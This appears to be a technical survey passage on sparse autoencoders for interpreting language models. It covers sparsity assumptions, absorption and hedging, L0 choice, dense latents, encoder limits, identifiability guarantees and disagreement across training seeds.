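If each feature also has about the same strength whenever it is active, then each squared term is proportional to the strength, and a linear function of the activation can predict the total. Such a function predicted the total almost perfectly for whole activations, but noticeably less well for the unpredictable part of the error. This suggests that this part is not simply a collection of ordinary features that the SAE has yet to learn.

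## The natural sparsity assumption

A language model may represent millions of features, but the text at any one position has only a few of the corresponding properties. The natural sparsity assumption is that only a small share of a network's features is active on any one input. If feature i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs, the average number of active features is

k = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

and the assumption requires k to be much smaller than m, the number of features. For example, a network with a million features, each active on one token in 5,000, has 200 active features on an average token. This average is the same whether or not the features tend to occur together.

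Training an SAE makes its latents sparse even if the network's features are not. Researchers justify training for sparsity with four claims that they often do not distinguish: that properties in the world are sparse, that a network's features are sparse, that the sparsest description of an activation is the one the network uses, and that people find sparse descriptions easier to read.

### Four claims about sparsity

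Many properties in the world are rare. Few texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge, for example. But others are always present, such as a word's position in its sentence and its part of speech.

A network can represent rare properties with features that are not sparse. Suppose every text has exactly one of 1,024 topics. A network could give each topic its own feature, so that one feature in 1,024 is active. It could also number the topics in binary with ten features, and on average half of them would be active. Two reasons to expect separate features are that a later layer can read each one with a single dot product, and that *Toy Models of Superposition* showed rare features can share dimensions with little interference. But a network may also represent its own state, such as how uncertain its next prediction is, and such a feature can matter at every position.

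Even if the network's features are sparse, another set of directions may describe the same activations with fewer active latents. Training the autoencoder then favours that set, whether or not the network uses those directions. Uniqueness theorems rule this out only under strict conditions.

A list of 100 active latents is easier to inspect than 4,096 nonzero numbers, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* notes that latents active on much of the data are hard to interpret from their activations alone. But a short list helps only if its labels are accurate, and the fact that a description is easy to read is not evidence that the network uses it.

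### How absorption works

Suppose a network stores two features in orthogonal directions of length one: p for words that begin with S, and c for the word "short". Whenever c is active, p is active too, so p is the parent and c the child. On the word "short", the activation is

x = p + c

An SAE with one latent for each feature represents x with two latents, each equal to 1. The SAE can instead merge the two directions in the child's latent, which can then reproduce x by itself. The parent's latent must then stay at zero on "short", so its encoder row changes from p to p − c.

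| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's encoder row and dictionary direction | p and p | p − c and p |
| Child's encoder row and dictionary direction | c and c | √2c and (p + c)/√2 |
| Latent values on p alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent values on p + c | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Sum of latent values on p + c | 2 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct every activation exactly, so the reconstruction error favours neither. The L1 penalty favours the merged version, in which the parent's latent does not activate on "short", an effect called absorption.

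Training can get there by small steps. Let the parent's encoder row be p − δc and let the child's dictionary direction point along c + δp. The reconstruction stays exact for any δ between 0 and 1, and the sum of the latent values on "short" is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. TopK has no L1 penalty, but merging still frees one of the k places for another latent, so the incentive is similar.

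Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced the effect with four artificial features in orthogonal directions. One was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE learned each correctly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features (the child) occur only when the common one (the parent) did, and the SAE absorbed the parent into the child. The parent's latent missed a fifth of the inputs where the parent was active. The other two features were unaffected.

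These activations would be the same if the network's own features were "short" and "begins with S but is not 'short'", in which case the SAE would have identified them correctly. To show that absorption has hidden a feature, researchers need evidence that the network also uses p on the word "short".

### Absorption in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues looked for such evidence in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In a layer 3 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, a single latent seemed to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that occur on S words, with recall, the share of S words that activate it.

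The main latent did not activate on "short", although a linear probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction as the main latent does when active.

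Ablating the "short" latent affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other. After the researchers removed the probe's S direction from that latent, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the S direction inside the "short" latent, which the activations alone could not have shown.

They then searched for similar cases automatically. They counted a case as absorption if the probe identified the first letter, every latent for that letter was inactive, and one other latent with a component along the probe direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more in SAEs with larger dictionaries or a lower L0. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent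 is only weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has moved the first-letter information to another position.

First letters are convenient because researchers always know the right answer. For a concept such as deception, they have no complete list of cases to check for gaps.

### Splitting and composition

Feature splitting is a milder effect, in which one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for lowercase "l" at the start of a word and another for uppercase "L". A classifier using both latents recognised the letter much better than one using either alone. If a researcher finds all the narrower latents, together they cover every case of the original feature.

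*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) compares splitting to a change of resolution in physics. In its example, a latent for scientists splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Neither dictionary is wrong on this view, but it remains unclear whether either matches a resolution the model uses.

Composition is harder to detect. Suppose a network stores colours and shapes as separate features in orthogonal directions, and each object has one of each. A blue square gives the activation

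x = blue + square

As with absorption, separate latents for "blue" and "square" have values that add up to 2, while a single latent for blue squares has a value of only 1.41. Training therefore favours one latent per pair. With two colours and two shapes, there are four separate features and four pairs, so covering the pairs doesn't require a larger dictionary. With ten of each, the separate features take 20 latents and the pairs take 100, so larger dictionaries have room for more of the pairs. The SAE may then have no latent for "blue", only latents for blue squares, blue circles and so on.

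Real SAEs show some sign of composition. Chanin and colleagues describe work by Bussmann and colleagues, who trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". However, it also favours sparse descriptions, so the model may not use these parts either.

Sparsity does not always favour pairs. If a picture contains three colours and three shapes, and each of the nine possible pairings needs its own latent, the six separate features are the sparser description. But when directions simply add, three pairs are enough, because

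(blue + square) + (red + circle) + (green + triangle)

is the same sum as the six separate features.

### Hedging

A larger dictionary makes absorption worse, but a smaller one can cause hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, a latent for one feature also takes on part of any correlated feature that has no latent. The reconstruction loss causes this, not the sparsity penalty, and it can happen even when the features don't form a hierarchy.

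The simplest case is an SAE with one latent, whose encoder row and dictionary direction are the same. Suppose the activation is p on 30% of inputs, p + c on 10%, and zero otherwise. If the latent's direction is turned by an angle θ from p towards c, the average squared error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that points exactly along p has an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when the latent is about 17 degrees from p and contains about 0.3 units of c for every unit of p. A stronger L1 penalty does not help, because c occurs only with p, so mixing in c does not make the latent active more often.

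In experiments with two features and a single latent, the effect depended on how the features occurred together. When the second feature was less likely to occur with the first, the latent included a negative component of the second. When the two were independent, the latent was correct, but the constant vector b included the second feature at a strength of 0.2, matching how often that feature occurred.

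To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, that part should disappear from the old latent. They therefore measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement they would expect along random directions. In one case, a new latent for style sheets removed a large component from an old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link to style sheets.

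On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested. They expect hedging to be normal in SAEs for language models, because nearly all features in language correlate somewhat with others and even very large dictionaries seem to miss features.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by making a small group of latents reconstruct the activation on its own, but that group then behaves like a small dictionary and hedges more. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two effects, which push the parent's encoder row in opposite directions. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner group a quarter of the full weight in the loss made the errors nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one and got better results on several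 tests than with either a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. They do not expect one set of weights to work for every feature.

### The choice of L0

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, where using fewer active latents simplifies the description but worsens the reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of active features, and that an SAE learns the wrong directions if its L0 is far from that value.

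One experiment used artificial activations built from 50 correlated features in orthogonal directions, with 11 active on average, to train BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature correctly. At 18, some latents mixed several features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was a mixture.

The mixtures nevertheless gave the better reconstruction. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE the researchers built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Someone making the standard comparison of reconstruction error at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. The researchers also proved that when L0 is below the true value, small changes away from the correct dictionary reduce the error. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution with its L0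 set to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution.

The mechanism resembles hedging, but it arises from too few active latents on each input rather than too few latents in the dictionary. It also mixes negatively correlated features. A latent for French poetry might include a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature because the two rarely occur together. Steering with such a latent would change many features at once, in combinations that may never have occurred in training.

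The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. In their toy model, the average overlap between dictionary directions, measured by absolute cosine similarity, was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on more than 100 classification tasks in which a probe could use only a few latents. Since many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, they conclude that most are too sparse.

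The evidence against very low L0 values is stronger than the evidence for an L0 of 200. In one Gemma layer, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range above 200. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so one value may not suit every latent. The best value also depends on the test. In the first-letter experiments by Chanin and colleagues, latents were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

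### Larger budgets and rare latents

Raising L0 can also make latents less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured what they call sensitivity, which is how often a latent that is active on a passage stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, and averaged the results over the dictionary sizes.

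| Active latents, k | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of rare latents | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Share of examples with a close cutoff | 10% | 27% | 54% |

Rare latents here are those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. A cutoff is close when the last latent selected scored almost the same as the first one excluded. Dictionary size made little difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 for 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents. Reconstruction improved as k rose.

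Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to how TopK ranks latents. With a large k, the cutoff falls among many weak activations, where a small change in wording can reorder them. Active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. When they added a training term that kept these latents ranked above their nearest competitors on paraphrases, sensitivity on new texts rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction. The added term made no real difference on Gemma 2 9B.

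The averages in the table may overstate how general the effect is. In the largest dictionary, sensitivity at k = 128 was 0.585 over five training runs, slightly above its average of 0.570 across all three values of k. The decline therefore seems to come mainly from the smaller dictionaries, although the 0.570 average rests on only three runs for each value. The researchers also measured sensitivity on the average of a passage's token activations, while the SAEs were trained mostly on single tokens. Such an average contains weak traces of many features, which could leave many latents close to the cutoff. Some rare latents also respond to particular words, and they *should* become inactive when a paraphrase removes those words.

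These results do not contradict the case for a higher L0, because a stable latent can still be incorrect. They may also be specific to TopK, because JumpReLU compares each latent's reading with that latent's own threshold instead of ranking latents against one another.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Many SAEs contain dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on half of them. If all of a network's features were sparse, these latents would have to be training artifacts. Some researchers have added penalties to remove them.

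*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests this explanation at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers removed the subspace spanned by the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on the result had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations.

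Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Some pairs track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or context. Others distinguish nouns, verbs and other meaningful words from words such as "the", or make next tokens that begin with a certain letter more likely. Some near the end of the model affect how uncertain the prediction is. Ablating one of these changed the spread of the model's predictions, but the change was much smaller when the researchers held fixed a later step that rescales the activations. This kind of information is useful at almost every token, so it makes sense for a network to represent it densely.

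One group of latents seems to track whatever the current text is about, so their meanings change from text to text and no fixed label would describe them. Steering with some pairs of these latents moved the model's continuation towards the topic that the steered latent had tracked in that text. A language model then judged which latent of the pair each continuation matched. For the pairs that steered best, it could not tell which latent matched in 2 to 5% of cases when it was given examples from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts.

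Only roughly 100 of the thousands of latents at layer 25 were dense. But each dense latent is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so an average of at least ten are active per token. The researchers can explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their removal test also applies to the whole subspace rather than to each latent within it. Because dense latents are so often active together, sparsity gives little guidance on which directions in that subspace are the right ones.

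### What each encoder can detect

An encoder's nonlinear function also limits which concepts its latents can isolate. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study the set of activations that turn a latent on, which they call the latent's receptive field. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when one dot product exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. For example, if three concepts lie along the same direction at strengths of 1, 2 and 3, no such latent can be active on the middle one alone.

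With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents, so its receptive field can have a more flexible shape. TopK can separate concepts that lie at different angles, even where a single flat boundary cannot. But it uses the same number of latents on every input, so it works well only if all concepts need the same number of dimensions. Curved features such as the weekday ring do not meet this condition because they need more than one dimension.

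Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with a perfect F1 score for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but their latents scored at most 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. In a second test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. The TopK SAE explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better, using more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

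They also designed an encoder called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between the activation and a set of learned points. The number of active latents can vary, but their values always add to 1. SpaDE isolated both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. Its latents were also the most accurate for the parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten classes of photograph in the image model DINOv2.

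However, SpaDE's success depends on the kind of concept Hindupur and colleagues tested. In all four experiments, the concepts excluded one another: each word had one part of speech and each photograph belonged to one class. In a language model, many features are active on the same token, and the activation is closer to a sum of features than to a point in one cluster. The researchers acknowledge this limit and do not propose SpaDE as the best SAE for every purpose. Their results are better evidence that different encoders can miss different concepts, even when their reconstruction error and L0 are similar.

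### Sparse activations and the model's computation

Critics argue that SAE training is likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model, because the loss does not depend on what the model does with an activation. Changing the encoder or the L0 would not answer this more general objection.

Suppose a model processes two numbers, x and y, separately, but the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve in its data. The curve will appear in the activations, and an SAE can learn latents that each represent a short piece of it, even though no later layer uses the relation between x and y.

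A model's own calculations can also produce structure in the activations that later layers don't use. For example, ten ReLU neurons can approximate x² if the next layer adds their values with the right weights. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation then matters to the rest of the model. The activation also varies along other directions as x changes, and an SAE has no information about which one the next layer uses. Similarly, in the example of colours and shapes, the activations are identical whether later layers use colour and shape separately or use each pair as a unit, so no sparsity setting can show which description matches how the model uses them.

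Defenders of SAEs reply that researchers can test a latent afterwards by steering or ablating it, as with the "short" latent. Critics accept that this gives some evidence, but intervening on a latent can have an effect merely because its direction is close to the one the model uses.

Defenders also reply that a description can be useful even if its units differ from the model's own. Latents for red squares and red circles together cover everything red, so a researcher can combine their effects to learn what red does. Critics object that the same argument would justify stopping at neurons, which describe an MLP's activation without any error. Defenders answer that people can understand "red square" but not a list of neuron values. That answer is weaker if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function.

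Some methods give the training process more information about the model. An end-to-end SAE learns partly from how its reconstruction changes the model's output, which should discourage latents that have no effect. Transcoders learn from an MLP's output as well as its input, but if the MLP only rotates the curve of x and y, a transcoder can still learn separate latents for pieces of the curve. Predicting the next step of the model's computation also doesn't remove the preference for latents that represent colour-shape pairs over separate latents for colours and shapes.

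The critics do not think their examples prove that the approach must fail. Some favour splitting up the model's weights directly, because the weights define the computation. This is difficult because a layer has far more weights than activations. Researchers would still need data to find out what each part means, since the same weights could separate safe inputs from dangerous ones or cats from dogs, depending on the model's inputs.

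## When the two assumptions are enough to recover the true features

If the linearity and natural sparsity assumptions both hold, the goal Cunningham and colleagues set in 2023 is for the SAE's dictionary to contain a direction that nearly matches each feature direction in the network. The SAE has to learn this dictionary, work out which features are active on each input and how strongly, and do both with an encoder that computes all the latent values in a single step. Each of these tasks can fail even when the others succeed.

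### Reading an activation with a known dictionary

In the easiest case, the researcher already knows the network's true directions and only needs to find their strengths. A layer in superposition has more directions than dimensions, so infinitely many sets of strengths reproduce any given activation. Assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few strengths are nonzero, can narrow these sets down to one.

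Suppose two different sets of strengths, each with at most k nonzero values, give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. The sparse answer is therefore unique if no group of 2k or fewer directions can cancel out. Checking every group is impossible for a large dictionary, so the classical guarantee uses a simpler quantity, the coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between any two directions.

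Suppose that s directions of length one do cancel:

c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₛdₛ = 0

Let c₁ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. If we take the dot product of the whole sum with d₁, the first term is c₁, and each of the other s − 1 terms is at most μ|c₁| in size. They can only cancel c₁ if (s − 1)μ is at least 1, so s must be at least 1 + 1/μ. No 2k directions can cancel if 2k is below this number, which gives the condition that Donoho and Elad published in 2003:

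k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries with n = 73,728 directions in D = 2,304 dimensions. So many directions cannot all be orthogonal, and the smallest coherence that geometry allows is

μ = √((n − D)/(D(n − 1))) ≈ 0.0205

The bound is then 24.9, so it guarantees a unique answer for up to 24 active features. Korznikov and colleagues ran these SAEs with 80 to 320 active latents.

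Even 24 is optimistic, because it requires the best conceivable arrangement of directions. If the 73,728 directions were random, the largest dot product among their 2.7 billion pairs would be about 0.13, which lowers the guarantee to four active features. A single pair of related features with a dot product of 0.4 lowers it to one, even if every other pair is orthogonal.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three directions at 120 degrees have a coherence of 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. Two active features can still be recovered there because strengths are never negative. If negative strengths were allowed, d₁ + d₂ could also be read as −d₃. The bound also depends on the most nearly parallel pair of directions in the dictionary, even though that pair causes no trouble on inputs where neither feature is active.

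If the feature directions are random, a layer can handle many more active features than the coherence bound guarantees. With high probability, no combination of 2k directions comes close to cancelling. More precisely, the directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, meaning that for some δ below 1, every list of strengths v with at most 2k nonzero values produces an activation whose squared length lies between (1 − δ)|v|² and (1 + δ)|v|². The number of dimensions this requires grows roughly as k ln(n/k), so the number of active features a layer can handle is nearly proportional to its width, whereas the coherence bound grows only with the square root of the width.

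In simulations with known features, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found that recovery began to work at around

D = 2k ln(n/k)

For 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, this gives a limit of about 190 active features. Having 320 active features would require almost 3,500 dimensions. If the features' directions are like random ones, the usual range of L0 includes values both below and above the limit. In a real network, the directions probably overlap more, at least for related features.

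Recovering the features depends as much on the method used to read them as on the dictionary. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a nonlinear search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000, ignoring constant factors that aren't known exactly. A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions lies between the two. Shi and colleagues caution that such bounds often seem to conflict only because they assume different decoders, distributions of feature values or permitted errors.

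### Learning the dictionary from activations

Without sparsity, nobody could recover the dictionary at all. If A is the true dictionary and z the true list of strengths, then for any invertible matrix M,

Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so the dictionary AM explains the activations just as well. A dictionary is identifiable if the assumptions rule out all such alternatives, apart from changes in the order and scale of the directions.

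Sparsity helps recover the true features because it confines activations to small subspaces. Suppose that activations are three-dimensional and each contains two features. All activations with features A and B lie in one plane, and all those with A and C lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of A. If A never occurs without B, there is no second plane, and the data don't determine the direction of A within the first. Recovery therefore depends on how varied the combinations of features are, as well as on how few are active.

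Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a strong version of this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features, that the dictionary has a form of the restricted isometry property, and that every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Earlier theorems compared the true dictionary only with others of the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues show that no dictionary with the same isometry property, whatever its size, can reproduce all the activations with fewer than K active directions per input. A dictionary with fewer directions can reproduce them only by using at least 2K directions on some inputs.

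The property rules out the degenerate dictionary that Gao and colleagues worried about, which has a separate direction for every possible activation, because many of those directions would be almost parallel. But the assumption about combinations is hard to meet, because 73,728 features already form 67 trillion sets of three. Hierarchies violate it, since every input that contains the word "short" also contains a word that begins with S. This is why the theorem does not exclude absorption.

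### What a one-step encoder misses

A unique solution is useful only if the method can find it. An SAE encodes each input in one step, whereas classical sparse coding runs a new search for each input. Statisticians call the one-step approach amortised inference because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all the inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's latent values and the best sparse values an unrestricted search would find.

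The example of three directions in a plane shows how the search differs. A simple version starts with all strengths at zero. At each step it takes the dot product of every direction with the part of the activation that is still unexplained, adds each result to that direction's strength, and sets negative strengths to zero. The usual method also subtracts a small sparsity penalty, which the table leaves out.

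| Step | Strengths for d₁ + d₂ | Strengths for 2d₁ + d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.50, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 1.50, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.88, 0 | 1.88, 0.75, 0 |
| 4 | 0.94, 0.94, 0 | 1.88, 0.94, 0 |
| Limit | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |

The first step of the search gives exactly the SAE encoder's output, but the encoder takes no further steps. In the second column, interference from the stronger feature hides the weaker one at first. The weaker feature appears once the search has accounted for most of the stronger one.

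O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder made of one matrix and one nonlinear function cannot recover every code that a sparse search can. The proof covers inputs with up to K active features, where K is at least two, in a layer that has fewer dimensions than features but enough for a sparse search to succeed. The encoder's values before the nonlinear function all lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the layer, and a function such as the ReLU cannot undo that compression. The theorem does not establish how far the encoder falls short of the search. In a small experiment with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features, encoders with an extra hidden layer predicted the features' true strengths better than an SAE encoder did, and wider hidden layers helped more.

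If the encoder were the only problem, researchers could keep an SAE's dictionary and replace the encoder with a search. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this in a setting where some combinations of features never occur in training. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, while the test data pair 1 with 3. A method that has separated the features should handle the new pair, but it will fail if it has learned to treat feature 2 as a sign of feature 1.

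With the true dictionary, a standard search algorithm called FISTA handled the new combinations almost perfectly for 50 to 10,000 features. A classifier trained on its output was about 97% accurate at judging whether feature 1 was strong. With an SAE's dictionary, the same search did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the dictionary's directions were badly wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the main obstacle.

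The encoder may still be partly responsible for the errors, since an SAE learns its dictionary through that encoder. Classical dictionary learning, which uses the slow search throughout training, did much better on small problems. With 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, the correlation between its recovered strengths and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 examples. SAEs did not match this when given more data. But the classical method also did poorly on large problems, with a correlation of only about 0.3 at 10,000 features. No known method learns an accurate dictionary at the scale of a language model.

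The true features of real activations are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare the methods on ordinary text classification. For Gemma-2-2B, average classifier accuracy over eight tasks was 95.8% with classical dictionary learning, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activations. They did not withhold any combinations in these tasks, so the results do not show whether the failure on new combinations also occurs in language models.

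### Guarantees for SAE training

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified SAE with no L1 penalty and no constants, whose encoder rows and dictionary directions are the same. They proved that the true dictionary achieves the lowest possible loss when overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The latent values can still be wrong. In one example, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The latent values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which rank the strongest feature below the first and miss the third entirely.

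The SAE's loss does not reflect this, because these latent values reproduce the activation (0.5, 0.2) exactly, with zero reconstruction error. The squared error in the strengths is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28.

Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers both the dictionary and the strengths when features are extremely sparse, meaning that each feature's probability of being inactive approaches one. Almost every input then has at most one active feature, so no other features interfere with it. The solution is also unique when the SAE has as many latents as there are features.

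The condition is very strict. If each of 73,728 features is inactive on 99.9% of tokens, about 74 are active on an average token. Each feature would have to occur only about once in 740,000 tokens for 95% of the tokens with any active feature to have exactly one. The proof also requires that no two directions have a positive dot product. A space of D dimensions can hold at most 2D such directions, or 4,608 in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. The theorem explains why sparsity helps, but it cannot apply to dictionaries as large as those researchers train on that model.

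To handle less sparse features, Cui and colleagues weight each coordinate of the activation separately in the reconstruction loss, giving smaller weights to coordinates that mix more features. They report that this made latents more interpretable. The weighting keeps the most mixed coordinates from dominating training, but it cannot restore feature strengths that have already cancelled, as in the example. It suits MLP neurons better than the residual stream, where the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

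Training can also get stuck. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two orthogonal features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Suppose the first latent has the encoder row (1, 1) and the decoder column (0.5, 0.5), and the second is dead. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5). The loss is well above zero, but the gradient is zero, so ordinary training stays there. Tang and colleagues prove that training can get stuck like this for many ways of dividing the features among latents that respond to several of them.

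One remedy is to reset dead latents, which lowered the final loss in an SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. But a low loss doesn't prove that an SAE has recovered the true features. Tang and colleagues show that when there are more latents than features, an SAE can reach zero loss without learning any feature's true direction, because it can rebuild a feature from several wrong directions.

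Their solution, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that ties a few latents to directions the researcher already knows. They tested it on artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and counted a feature as recovered if an encoder row's cosine similarity with it was above 0.95. Recovery of unanchored features rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, with or without anchors. The recovery rate without anchoring depends heavily on the set-up. On different artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that most designs recovered only 7 to 9% of features.

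The artificial data also fall outside Tang and colleagues' theory, because they had ten features active on an average input and the theory is accurate only when that number is far less than one. On activations from the image model CLIP, anchoring 30 classes of photograph raised the recovery of the other classes from 0 to about 24%. The standard for success was the average activation of each class, which may not be a direction the network uses. Anchoring also needs labelled examples of some features, and the main appeal of SAEs is that they don't need labels.

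In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) changed the training algorithm to control how often each latent is active. Their method lowers a latent's encoder bias if the latent is active too often and raises it if the latent is almost never active. They proved that a simplified version recovers all the features when the activations are sparse, nonnegative sums of unknown directions that meet certain conditions. They believe this is the first such proof for an SAE training algorithm.

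In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues explain that a latent reliably learns a single feature when it activates as often as that feature occurs. Since features differ widely in frequency, the practical version of the method divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this version reconstructed activations about as well as the best alternatives at the same sparsity, and its latents were more consistent across runs than TopK's. The proof does not extend to these activations, because nobody has shown that they meet its conditions.

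### Training again from a different starting point

If the true dictionary is unique and training finds it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder row and pairing by dictionary direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

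Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in just one SAE. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Many of the unshared latents had accurate labels, so a researcher who trains a single SAE would have no reason to suspect that they depend on the seed.

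Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the size of the dictionary. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information already in the smaller SAE, and they could instead replace its counterparts there with it.

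On GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, Leask and colleagues found both kinds. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete. The larger ones were not atomic, because some of their latents closely resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once. The second SAE that broke "Einstein" into parts is further evidence of this. Leask and colleagues doubt that larger dictionaries will converge on a canonical set, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

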